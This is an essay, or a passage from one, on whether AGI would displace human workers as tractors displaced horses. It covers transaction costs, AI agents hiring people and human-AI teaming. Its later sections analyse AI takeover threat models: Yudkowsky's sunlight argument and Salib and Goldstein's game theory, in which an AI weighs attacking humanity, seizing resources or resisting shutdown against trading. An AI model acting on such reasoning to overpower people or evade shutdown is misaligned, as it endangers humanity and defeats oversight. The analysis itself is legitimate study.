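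The tractor is perhaps the best comparison, since it displaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had cut the need for farm labour by the equivalent of 1.7 million workers, more than a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Farm workers could take jobs in towns that tractors couldn't do, but trucks and cars had taken over the horses' work there too. AGI would put people closer to the horse's position, because it could also do the jobs they would move to.

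### Are people harder to replace?

Maxwell Tabarrok argued in February 2025 that people differ from horses in three ways. One, which he also raises against Barnett, is that AI isn't a perfect substitute for people, so people can specialise where its lead is smallest. Computers multiply ten-digit numbers easily but struggle to move around a room, and the reverse is true of people. He thinks engines were about a hundred times better than horses at everything, so horses had nothing to specialise in.

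The history doesn't support Tabarrok's claim that horses and tractors were perfect substitutes. Olmstead and Rhode call them imperfect substitutes in the early decades, which is why so many farms kept both. Tabarrok's commenters pointed out that horses also steer themselves, feed themselves, heal and reproduce. In the example of the horse and the tractor, the tractor is five times better at ploughing and ten times better at haulage, so they aren't perfect substitutes, but the horse still isn't worth keeping.

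Horses were protected because tractors couldn't yet do certain jobs at a reasonable cost. Once they could, factories made as many tractors as farmers would buy. The copying objection to Smith's argument is the same point applied to AI. One of Tabarrok's commenters estimated that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a new human worker, but about 20 minutes to start up a new AI worker.

A person's upkeep then works like a minimum wage. If someone has to earn $2 an hour to live, and an AI that can do the same work costs 10 cents an hour, the person has to do as much work in one hour as the AI does in twenty.

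How many people would clear that bar depends heavily on what AI can't yet do. In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee listed common sense, working out how to reach a goal and having useful new ideas among people's advantages over machines, and thought machines were unlikely to take over from human labour within ten years. That forecast was right, but AI agents now plan and carry out long projects, and the mental advantages they listed no longer look safe.

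The point about physical work has held up better. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that no robot could clear a table as well as a restaurant busboy. In this year's scenarios by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, which run to 2030, AI still does only cognitive work. This modeling choice doesn't measure how good robots are, but it suggests that economists expect physical work to take longer to automate.

The cost of a robot may not protect people for long once it can do the work. A commenter on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggested spreading that cost over three years of 16-hour days, or about 17,500 hours. A person on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 would earn about $127,000 in that time. A robot that worked at a person's pace would be cheaper if its price, power and repairs together came to less than that.

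Tabarrok accepts that robots could be a problem. His worst case is fairly expensive robots with humanlike intelligence, which would take many jobs without making society much richer. He considers this unlikely because he expects AI's intelligence to keep improving too. Several commenters disagreed with this reasoning, since cheaper and more capable robots would leave even less reason to hire people.

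### Can people use the new machines?

Tabarrok's next difference is that people can use tools, while a horse can't drive a tractor. Farmers still earn a living although food prices have plummeted, because technology lets each farmer grow much more. He expects AI to lead to many inventions that make people more productive, and to more investment in equipment for them to use. He also notes that wages have risen over the past few centuries even though the number of workers multiplied, and those extra workers were truly perfect substitutes for the existing ones.

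But people equipped horses with better tools too. Canals, for example, let a horse move 50 times as much. Breeders also made farm horses heavier and stronger in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Investment in farm power then shifted to tractors because they earned a higher return.

The author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts this into a small model, in the comments. Some output comes from people working with equipment, and some from machines that work alone:

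*Y = H × L^a × E^(1−a) + R × M*

Here *L* is labour, *E* is the equipment people use, and *M* is the stock of machines that work alone. *H* and *R* measure how good the technology of each kind is. If *R* grows faster than *H*, owners shift their capital away from people's equipment, as Trammell warned. If labour gets two-thirds of the income where people work, the wage is proportional to

*H × √(H/R)*

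Better tools for people raise the wage, and better machines that work alone lower it:

| Yearly improvement in tools for people | Yearly improvement in machines that work alone | Yearly change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | +2% |
| 2% | 6% | 0% |
| 2% | 10% | −2% |
| 5% | 10% | +2.5% |

Tools for people therefore have to improve at least a third as fast as the machines that replace them, or wages fall. In the third row, wages halve in about 35 years. The model is simple and leaves out tasks that machines can't do, but it illustrates the problem with relying on people's ability to use tools. Someone also has to find it worthwhile to build those tools.

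Workers can also become less productive because their surroundings change. Another commenter noted that horses arguably became less productive in cities because people rebuilt the roads for cars and left nowhere to tie up a horse. Similarly, if a job consists mostly of talking to colleagues, and 99% of those colleagues are AIs, a person may get worse at it without becoming less intelligent.

Tabarrok expects people to adapt by becoming managers. Once AI does the work of research assistants, he writes, everyone can run a laboratory or a company staffed by AI. That works if AI is good at assisting but bad at managing. The radiologists Garicano describes benefit from a similar gap in AI's abilities, but AGI would by definition close it.

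### Who owns the machines, and what do they buy?

The remaining difference is that people own AI and will spend what it earns. Tabarrok thinks much of that money will go to other people's work, because spending tends to shift towards whatever is hardest to automate. He notes that Google made research far cheaper, and people spent the savings on restaurants and healthcare rather than on more Google. He also expects rich people to want handmade goods for their status, and laws to keep AI out of some professions, but his case doesn't rest on these. Tractors made people richer too, but most of the money went on things that horses couldn't provide.

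Brynjolfsson and McAfee think people's best protection is that customers want some things done by other people. Audiences want to watch human actors and athletes, and regulars go to a bar partly to see the bartender. A better machine doesn't meet that kind of demand, so this protection doesn't depend on AI's present limits, as the first two differences do. Restrepo would disagree, since he expects compute to replace human warmth too.

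In 1999 the United States had about 5.3 million horses and other equines, almost all kept for recreation, and more of them lived on farms than in 1960. As people got richer, they paid for more horses that did no useful work. That is mildly encouraging for people, but the total was still only about a fifth of what it had been in 1918.

Tabarrok warns that if people lived mostly in virtual worlds and mainly wanted status goods that only AI could make, their spending would no longer support human workers.

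His commenters worry more about ownership. One wrote that people own AI systems now, but at least some AIs may eventually own themselves, and perhaps one another. Tractors never kept their own earnings, but if AIs did, human preferences would govern a shrinking share of the economy's spending. That could happen if a misaligned AI took control or if the law allowed AIs to keep their earnings. Salib and Goldstein's plan to let AIs own property might help the safety claim while weakening this part of the income claim.

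### What the comparison leaves out

Owners decided how many horses there would be. In 1920, American farms had more than 8 million geldings (castrated males) and only about 129,000 stallions. When horses stopped being profitable, their owners could shrink the population by not breeding replacements, and few animals had to starve. Nobody controls human births like that. If demand for labour collapsed, the same number of people would still be looking for an income.

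An unwanted horse had an owner, who often went on feeding it, while a person out of work has to rely on savings, family or the state. But people, unlike horses, can own land or other capital, and those who do have an income that doesn't depend on their wage.

People can also vote, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect voters to demand a share of the wealth or restrictions on machines that destroy jobs. If governments ignore them, people can revolt. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that horses, as far as anyone can tell, accepted their fate without protest.

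Britain's handloom weavers protested, but that didn't save their wages. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. In August 1819, a crowd of perhaps 60,000 gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke it up by force. Acemoglu and Johnson think this lack of power is a large part of why weavers and other workers gained so little from the new machines. Workers in today's democracies have more power. But a strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers, so workers could lose some of that power along with their jobs.

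Horses had human advocates in the Horse Association of America, which campaigned against tractors in the 1920s and blamed them for farm bankruptcies, but had little effect on sales. Many Amish communities still plough with horses because their religious rules restrict tractors. One commenter jokingly compared the Amish, from a horse's point of view, to an aligned superintelligence. The horses would lose this work if the Amish changed their beliefs.

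## When does dealing with people cost more than they produce?

Horses needed many hours of care from American farmers as well as feed. Employing people also takes more than a wage, because somebody has to find the worker, explain the job, wait for the work, check it, and decide how far to trust the person who did it. Economists call these transaction costs. Ricardo's theorem assumes they are zero, but they may determine whether an AI that could do the job itself in a few minutes hires anyone.

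### The break-even point

In the food and repairs example, the AI gains from hiring a person for a repair only if it spends less than 99 food, or 356 seconds of compute, on dealing with them.

The compute spent on instructing a person and checking their work comes out of that person's pay. A repair would earn them 100 food if exchange took no compute, and each minute of compute spent on supervision lowers that by nearly 17. A person who needs three minutes of supervision per repair can therefore earn at most 50 food, and one who needs five minutes can earn at most 17.

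The allowance shrinks as AI gets better at repairs:

| Repairs AI can do in an hour of compute | Compute saved by one human repair | Compute the AI can afford to spend on the person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 seconds | 356 seconds |
| 100 | 36 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 500 | 7.2 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | none |

Transaction costs also matter more as AI gets faster. In the original example, if exchange is free and AI becomes a thousand times faster at both food and repairs, the window for trade stays the same. But a repair would then take the AI only 0.36 seconds of compute. If explaining the job to a person still took 30 seconds, the explanation would use more than 80 times the compute saved by handing off the repair. The window survives only if the compute AI needs to deal with people falls about as fast as the compute it needs for everything else.

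Some of that will probably happen, since a better AI may need less compute to write clear instructions. The wait for a person to finish is harder to shorten. The AI can do other work in the meantime, but the broken machine stands idle. If the person takes an hour to repair it and the AI would have taken six minutes, hiring the person idles the machine for another 54 minutes. A machine that makes more than 110 food an hour loses more in that time than the gain from trade.

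Mistakes can also make human work cost more than it produces. If one human repair in fifty wrecks a machine worth 5,000 food, and the AI never makes that mistake, the average loss is 100 food per repair, which leaves nothing to pay the person with.

Employers can spread some of these costs over a long working relationship. An hour of compute spent training someone could have produced 1,000 food, and at a gain of 99 food per repair, the AI recovers that after eleven repairs. If the AI could do 500 repairs an hour itself, the gain would be only 1 food per repair, and it would need 1,000 repairs. So people would do better in jobs that stay the same for years than in jobs that change as fast as AI does.

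### Why don't people trade with ants?

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace's essay *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) argues that this comparison is wrong about why we don't, since ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing pests off crops or carrying glue into cracks.

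A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 in sugar, and she guesses that $5 would be enough to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams of meat a day from a carcass, and the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that. A colony could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour.

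Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Being able to convey even a very simple offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden if they all leave the house, would benefit both sides. AI can talk to people, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply.

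Grace concedes, though, that ants can do things people can't, while at some point AI will probably be able to do everything people can. We would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, because AI could become very powerful before it can do every job.

I think Grace is right about ants, but her $5 covers only their wages. Suppose a cleaner would take 20 minutes to clean the cafeteria floor and cost about $12. The ants are then worth hiring only if explaining and checking the job takes less than about 11 minutes of the cleaner's time. A shared language would reduce that time but not eliminate it, and ants that could talk might still be unable to follow any instruction that differed much from what they normally do.

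Working horses are a better test than ants of whether communication is enough. They learned commands and did useful work every day in return for food, but farmers still replaced them with tractors, which needed less looking after. Ants have no such replacement, because nobody can yet build a robot as small and cheap. An AI that could design a good repair robot would only have to design it once, and could then make copies without explaining the job to each one.

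An AI's greater speed is a weaker reason to avoid dealing with people than it sounds. An AI that works a hundred times as fast as a person could do almost 17 hours' worth of human work during a ten-minute conversation. But the conversation needn't use all of its compute, so the delay causes a large loss only when other work can't continue without the answer.

### AI agents that hire people

AI agents began recruiting people this year, which gives some idea of what dealing with people involves. The best-known marketplace, RentAHuman, launched in February to let agents pay people for physical tasks. Later that month it had more than 11,000 job ads, according to Semafor, including ones offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $100 an hour to play exhibition badminton. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

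AI does much less of the hiring than the site's premise suggests. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 task listings collected on 31 May. Only 72 were labeled as requested by an agent or bot, and those came from 20 display names. Nobody had verified the labels, and 404 of the 779 listings were already cancelled. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

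The payments are also small. In October, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the platform paid someone in Budapest $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". Another listing paid €9 for walking in slow circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video.

RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people available for work, about a thousand for every listing in YeckehZaare's sample. The sample wasn't exhaustive, and it counted advertisements rather than payments, so the total paid is unclear. But far more people are offering to work for AI than there are jobs.

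Checking the work is a large part of these jobs. YeckehZaare found that 37% of listings called for a photo as proof, 31% called for proof of identity, and 56% scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of how much the worker had to reveal or do. Listings labelled as coming from agents called for photos more often than those from people (57% against 35%), but YeckehZaare treats such differences as hypotheses because there were so few requesters. These demands move part of the transaction cost onto workers, who must take the photos and hand over personal details without extra pay.

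The startup Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. In April, Luna was paying one worker $24 an hour and two others $22. The shop had lost $13,000 since it opened, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

Luna's first dismissal shows how supervision can go wrong on both sides. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot it and had to be told to look it up, The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reported in August. Andon Labs also takes on some of the burden of establishing trust. It formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so they don't have to rely on Luna's word (Fortune, 2026).

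In all these cases, the AI needs people because it has no body. No one has yet had to decide whether employing a person is worth the trouble when the AI could stock the shelves itself.

### Does adding a person still help?

Experiments can show whether a person improves the result when AI is already good at the task. The classic example was a 2005 online chess tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one will usually make its play worse, although many people took the 2005 result as a sign that human and machine together would always beat the machine alone.

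The largest collection of evidence from other fields supports the same conclusion. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a system of AI agents that finds experiments on people working with generative AI and combines their results. By late October it had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The researchers measure differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

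People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would rank at about the 70th percentile of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better, the people or the AI. On the same assumption, the average team would rank at about the 36th percentile of the stronger partner's scores.

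The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that the effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task. Adding AI improved on the person's result by 0.46 when people were better, but adding a person lowered the AI's result by 0.54 when AI was better. Radiologists, for example, gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, and their average performance didn't improve.

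This counts against the idea that people will always have something to add, and the problem may be worse than these results suggest. Vaccaro and colleagues include only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments must have used AI well behind today's. They also warn that results varied enormously between experiments, that relatively few experiments tested AI alone, and that their own checks of the AI agents' work were small.

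The experiments test comparative advantage less directly, because they score the quality of the finished work and ignore any compute the person saved. In Ricardo's theory, the two partners also do different jobs. The evidence on this point is slightly encouraging, since teams that divided the work between person and AI tended to do better, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation.

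Some people still improve on what AI can do alone. In a data science competition described in *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), people working with AI outperformed both people and AI working alone. Participants said they judged when a result was unsatisfactory, worked out the likely cause and decided what the AI should try next. These management skills helped because the AI was worse at them. An AI that could judge its own results as well as the participants did would need their help much less.

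### When people coordinate better than AI

A person's management skills could become more valuable as AI gets better at everything else. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) start by asking, as the economist Ronald Coase did in his work on transaction costs, why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. They answer that people get in each other's way as a firm grows. Information gets lost between colleagues, and workers' goals diverge from the firm's.

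The model gives each worker two abilities. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, and coordination determines how well output holds up as the firm grows. Companies can rent as many copies of an AI as they like, and the model expresses pay as a multiple of the rent for one copy.

In their example, coders are good at coding and bad at writing, writers are the reverse, and coordinators are bad at both. A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70. In a firm of seven she earns 2.41, because she makes the other six more productive.

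When AI that matches the average person arrives, all 14 people in the example keep their jobs. Teams that combine different strengths can still beat copies of one AI, since the copies all have the same weaknesses. But pay drops from 4.15 to 2.90 for the specialists and from 2.41 to 1.30 for the coordinators.

If AI then becomes better than every person at both coding and writing, but no better at coordination, coordinators earn more than specialists (0.48 against 0.39), but still only about half of what a copy of the AI costs. A person would need a much bigger lead in coordination to earn more than the AI.

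The equations in Imas and colleagues give a simple rule for how much bigger. Take a firm of AI copies that has grown to its most productive size, *m*, and an AI that is equally good at every task. The most the firm would pay a person, as a multiple of the rent of one AI copy, is

*(person's competence ÷ AI's competence) + ln(1 + m) × (person's coordination − AI's coordination)*

The first part shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more competent, but the second part doesn't, because a good coordinator raises the output of every copy in the firm, and that help is worth more when each copy produces more. The coordinator reduces the cost of working together, while the human worker in the repairs example adds to it.

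In another of their examples, the AI's competence rises to 12 times the coordinator's, while its coordination stays at 0.2 against the coordinator's 0.9. The coordinator then earns about 1% more than a copy of the AI. If the AI also learned to coordinate, the premium would disappear quickly:

| AI's coordination (the person's is 0.9) | Most productive size of an all-AI firm | Most the firm would pay the person (one AI copy = 1) |
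|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 0.08 |

The contrary case holds only if AI is brilliant at individual tasks and very poor at teamwork. It also depends on measuring pay relative to the price of renting an AI copy. If a copy rented for a few cents an hour, a human coordinator who earned slightly more than that still couldn't buy food at today's prices.

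AI agents currently have trouble working together. Imas and colleagues cite research in which groups of AI agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, and in which adding agents cut performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70%. They also cite an estimate by Noam Brown of OpenAI that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs.

This may not last. Copies of the same AI can pass one another an entire codebase or line of reasoning without summarising it, and they can all work towards the same goal. A person working between them has to read a summary and write one back. In the model, if AI's coordination score passes 1, output per copy keeps rising however large the firm gets, so a single AI firm takes over any sufficiently large market and human coordinators start to lose their jobs.

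In the example, human specialists still have work even when AI surpasses everyone at both competence and coordination. Their market is too small for one giant firm to take over, and they keep their jobs by accepting pay low enough to compete with the AI. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes AI that has only just crossed that threshold, and they don't consider what happens to the specialists if it keeps improving.

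## Would a stronger AI rather trade than take?

An AI will hire people if their work is worth more to it than the trouble of arranging the work. But an AI strong enough to overpower people could instead take their land, energy and chips and do the work itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a stronger AI would take rather than trade. In September 2024 he argued against the popular claim that superintelligences would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so big.

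### The price of a little sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, agrees that a superintelligence would lose very little by sparing Earth. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the sunlight if it left a gap for Earth. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his wealth is about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it, and argues that a superintelligence likewise won't spare Earth just because the loss would be small.

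Yudkowsky thinks that to trade with a superintelligence, people would have to turn their sunlight into something it valued more than whatever it could make with the same light, and he thinks it would be odd if they could. He compares this to trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. The Oreo might be worth more than that to Arnault, but he won't pay $77 if he can get one elsewhere for less.

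The earlier estimate for one person's cropland also supports him if we extend it to all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Each person's share of that sunlight is about 22 megawatts, which could power about 2,200 H100 chips, enough to match somewhere between two and 2,200 people.

People could live on far less than 22 megawatts each. Yudkowsky estimates that everyone's bodies together need 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. But he doesn't expect an AI with no interest in people to leave them even that much.

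The main reply is that a superintelligence would spare Earth if it cared about people even slightly. One LessWrong reader asked Yudkowsky to address the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that superintelligences might care a little about what happens to people. Another estimated that Arnault has given away about $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in Yudkowsky's example. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault chooses his own causes and you are unlikely to be one of them. One defender imagined people begging GPT-100 to spare Earth, and GPT-100 replying that GPT-99 and all the earlier models would then want an Earth too.

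Another objection is that an AI might care about humans a little, but not enough to keep them alive. If it were dismantling the planet, keeping someone alive might require a space habitat, and an AI willing to spend only a dollar on that person wouldn't build one.

The hope that AI will care slightly about humans seems reasonable, especially since sparing them would take only a small share of its resources. But that hope depends on the AI's values. An AI that cared would spare even people who had nothing to sell, so comparative advantage adds nothing to this reply.

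Another reader raised an objection that doesn't depend on kindness. Yudkowsky shows that an AI would lose something by sparing people, but not that it would lose less by killing them. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, for example, but presumably has more to lose than to gain by doing so. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anybody noticed, and lose almost nothing. The objector expected such technology to develop gradually, giving people time to build defences.

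### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein use game theory to work out when an AI would choose peace. Their model has two players, people and AIs, and each can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. For AIs, it means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. A limited attack would invite retaliation, so Salib and Goldstein assume that any attacker tries to disable the other side permanently.

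| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that if people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

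People could try to avoid a war by promising not to delete the AI. Suppose they agree to treat it decently but keep it working for them, which gives the AI 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But this works only because the two sides have 5,000 to share, the amount a lone attacker would win. If a lone attacker could win only 3,999, the two sides could not split that amount so that the AI got more than 1,000 and people got more than 3,000. People would also be tempted to break a promise that cost them money, and the AI would know it.

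The two sides can't rely on a peace treaty either, because if one of them broke it, no court would be left to hear the case.

Salib and Goldstein therefore turn to ordinary contracts. People might sell an AI some computing time in return for a cancer treatment. Without a court, whoever receives their half first does better to keep it and give nothing back. If the cheated side can sue, both do better to keep their word. In the model, each contract that both sides honour is worth 3 to each of them.

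Each contract earns each side only 3, far less than the 5,000 it could win by attacking, but the two sides can keep signing contracts, whereas a war ends the game. After 1,667 contracts, each side has earned 5,001.

### The rights they would give AI

The right to make contracts wouldn't be worth much to an AI by itself, so Salib and Goldstein would also let AIs own property and sue for damage, giving them three rights that corporations already have. Otherwise an AI's owner could take what it earned, and people could use threats to get what they wanted from it.

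Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs broad privacy rights and the rights to improve themselves and reproduce. A self-improving AI might quickly become strong enough to win a war. Privacy would make an AI's strength hard to judge, and wars are more likely when two sides disagree about who would win. The law could also require AIs to disclose how they use their compute and forbid them to invest in weapons. Salib and Goldstein would base fines on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

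*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that an AI should own its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and the compute it needs to exist, and that nobody should be able to take these away. That rule would seem to prevent people from shutting down a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that AI rights would outlaw an off-switch by arguing that human rights often conflict and legal systems have ways to resolve those conflicts. Salib and Goldstein are less worried about losing the off-switch, because they expect people to override AI rights quickly if an AI tries to take over and fails.

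Their plan is only for AIs of moderate power. People can control weaker AIs without it. An AI that could easily overpower everyone would have no reason to respect the arrangement, and if the first candidates for rights are that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." In episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Salib whether the dilemma disappears when one side knows it can win, and Salib agreed that it does.

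Salib and Goldstein think even a superintelligence could count as moderately powerful. It would have a reason to keep the peace as long as it would lose something in a war, or had better uses for its compute than the jobs people could do.

Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI become too powerful. It could earn money, buy compute, and attack when it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk because war without rights is practically certain in their model, so at worst rights would delay the war and make it more destructive. That defence depends on the prisoner's dilemma being the right description. They acknowledge that other models could allow peace from the start, in which case rights could strengthen an AI that wouldn't otherwise have attacked.

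### Fear of being attacked first

Salib and Goldstein admit that war is still possible even with contracts. Each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, and to attack if it expects an attack.

The payoffs show how much fear the arrangement can stand. A trader whom the other side attacks gets nothing, while one who attacks gets 5,000 against a peaceful opponent and 1,000 against a hostile one. The AI should therefore keep trading only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below a certain level:

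| What the AI would earn from trading for good | Highest chance of attack at which it should still trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |
| 30,000 | 96% |

At 1,667 contracts, where trade is barely better than a unilateral attack, a one-in-a-thousand fear that the other side will attack would be enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be much larger. If so, peace could survive a lot of mistrust. They also suggest giving AIs rights early, while people could still exploit them, to show that people intend to cooperate.

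Mistrust is more dangerous when the balance of power is shifting. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies an idea from the study of war. A side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it has the upper hand, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still can. People would be the declining side. Salib and Goldstein argue that promises not to delete AIs have the same credibility problem, but think trade avoids it because both sides gain. That helps only if people believe the AI will still gain from trading with them after it has become much stronger.

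### How patient would the AI have to be?

The figure of 1,667 contracts is based on valuing a contract signed years from now the same as one signed today. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say they ignore discounting (valuing later gains less than immediate ones) and that including it would generally just mean more contracts were needed before trade became the better option.

This is true only for a very patient AI. Let *d* be the value today of getting 1 in the next round. It is below 1 if the AI is impatient, or if there is some chance that trade will have ended by then. Trading forever is then worth

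*3 + 3d + 3d² + ... = 3 / (1 − d)*

| Discount factor *d* | Value of trading forever |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 |

Trade beats 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the total never passes 3,000, however many contracts the two sides sign.

How strict the 0.9994 threshold is depends on how often the players choose between war and trade. In the interview, Salib describes them as choosing every day. A daily discount factor of 0.9994 compounds to about 0.80 over a year, so the AI would prefer trade unless it valued next year's gains at least 20% less than today's. Most investors are more patient than that. If the players chose only once a year, though, the AI would prefer trade only if it discounted the next year's gains by no more than 0.06%.

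However long a round lasts, an AI that discounts next year by 5% will trade only if a year's gains from trade are worth more than 5% of what it could win in a war. With one contract a day, the AI earns 1,095 a year, or 22% of the 5,000 it could win in a war. So the daily version of the game assumes that five years of trade with people are worth about as much as everything an AI could gain by defeating them. That may be plausible while AI still depends on human workers for much of what it needs, but it is a strong assumption about an AI that can do all the work itself.

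Patience makes peace more likely in this model, but *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a highly rational, practically immortal AI might care so much about securing its future that it would take over "given the slightest opportunity". The results differ because Salib and Goldstein give the winner a single payoff of 5,000, after which the game stops.

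### What the winner keeps

A real winner would go on using the land, power stations and chips it had captured. Suppose they earn it something in every later round, on top of the 5,000:

| What the attacker wins | Contracts before trade is ahead, without discounting | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,667 | 0.9994 |
| 5,000, and 2 a round afterwards | 5,001 | 0.9998 |
| 5,000, and 2.9 a round afterwards | 50,001 | 0.99998 |
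| 5,000, and 3 a round afterwards | never | none |

If the captured resources earn an AI as much as trade did, the gains from trade never catch up with the gains from taking, however patient the AI is. This returns to Yudkowsky's comparison between what people's work is worth and what an AI could do with the land and light that support them.

Salib and Goldstein also assume that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, whatever it has already earned from trade. An appendix gives a three-round example in which each round of trade is worth 4 and a successful attacker ends up with 10. After two rounds of trade, a player has 8 and can reach 12 by trading once more, so trade looks better than attacking. But if a successful attacker kept its 8, it would finish with 18.

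Both players would then attack in the last round. Knowing this, they would have no reason to hold off in any earlier round, so cooperation would fail from the start. Salib and Goldstein say in another footnote that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. Their appendix therefore supports their argument less than it seems to, although the argument for an open-ended game doesn't depend on it.

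### Odds and damage

The attacker could also lose, or destroy much of what it was fighting for. If an AI had only a 50% chance of winning the 5,000, the attack would be worth 2,500 on average, and trade would be worth more after 834 contracts.

Salib and Goldstein give another example in which people and AIs would each have a 50% chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of everything. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both do better under any agreement that gives them more than that. The same sum works for other odds:

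| AI's chance of winning | Share of resources that war destroys | What the AI expects from war | The most people could keep in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

There is always some deal that both sides would prefer to war, but people's share shrinks as the AI gets stronger. A strong enough AI might never have to go to war, because people would do better to hand over most of what they owned than to fight.

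People could keep more if they could do more damage in a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than people. If people could destroy half of everything the AI wanted, even an AI with a 99% chance of winning could expect only about half from a war. This would deter the AI only if it believed that the system worked and that it couldn't disable the system first.

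The same reasoning weakens Yudkowsky's sunlight argument a little. If a superintelligence already controlled the rest of the solar system, taking Earth's light would add only 4.5 parts in 10 billion to its income, so a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything in the attempt would be enough to deter it. But an AI still confined to Earth has much more to gain from Earth's resources. Leaving people alone would also be risky, since they might build a rival AI.

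An AI with little to lose might attack even with a very small chance of success. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which people and an AI make hamburgers and cat videos. For a person who makes 100 videos a day, the post concludes that the AI would try to seize the person's energy even with one chance in fifty thousand of succeeding. This calculation leaves out the trade the AI would lose. The AI saves 1,000 joules a day by trading and could capture 1,000,000, so its break-even odds on these figures are one in a thousand. That is still alarmingly low, and it assumes that nobody punishes a failed attempt.

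Thompson, who modelled the theft of zinc, is more optimistic, because victims can change their behaviour. People who expect an AI to steal what they make may stop making it, so a patient AI that wanted the goods would have to pay for them in advance. Thompson bases this on the economist Peter Leeson's account of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule, where villages that might be robbed by traders produced goods only after the traders had paid. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at once, one of which is that people have no way of withdrawing.

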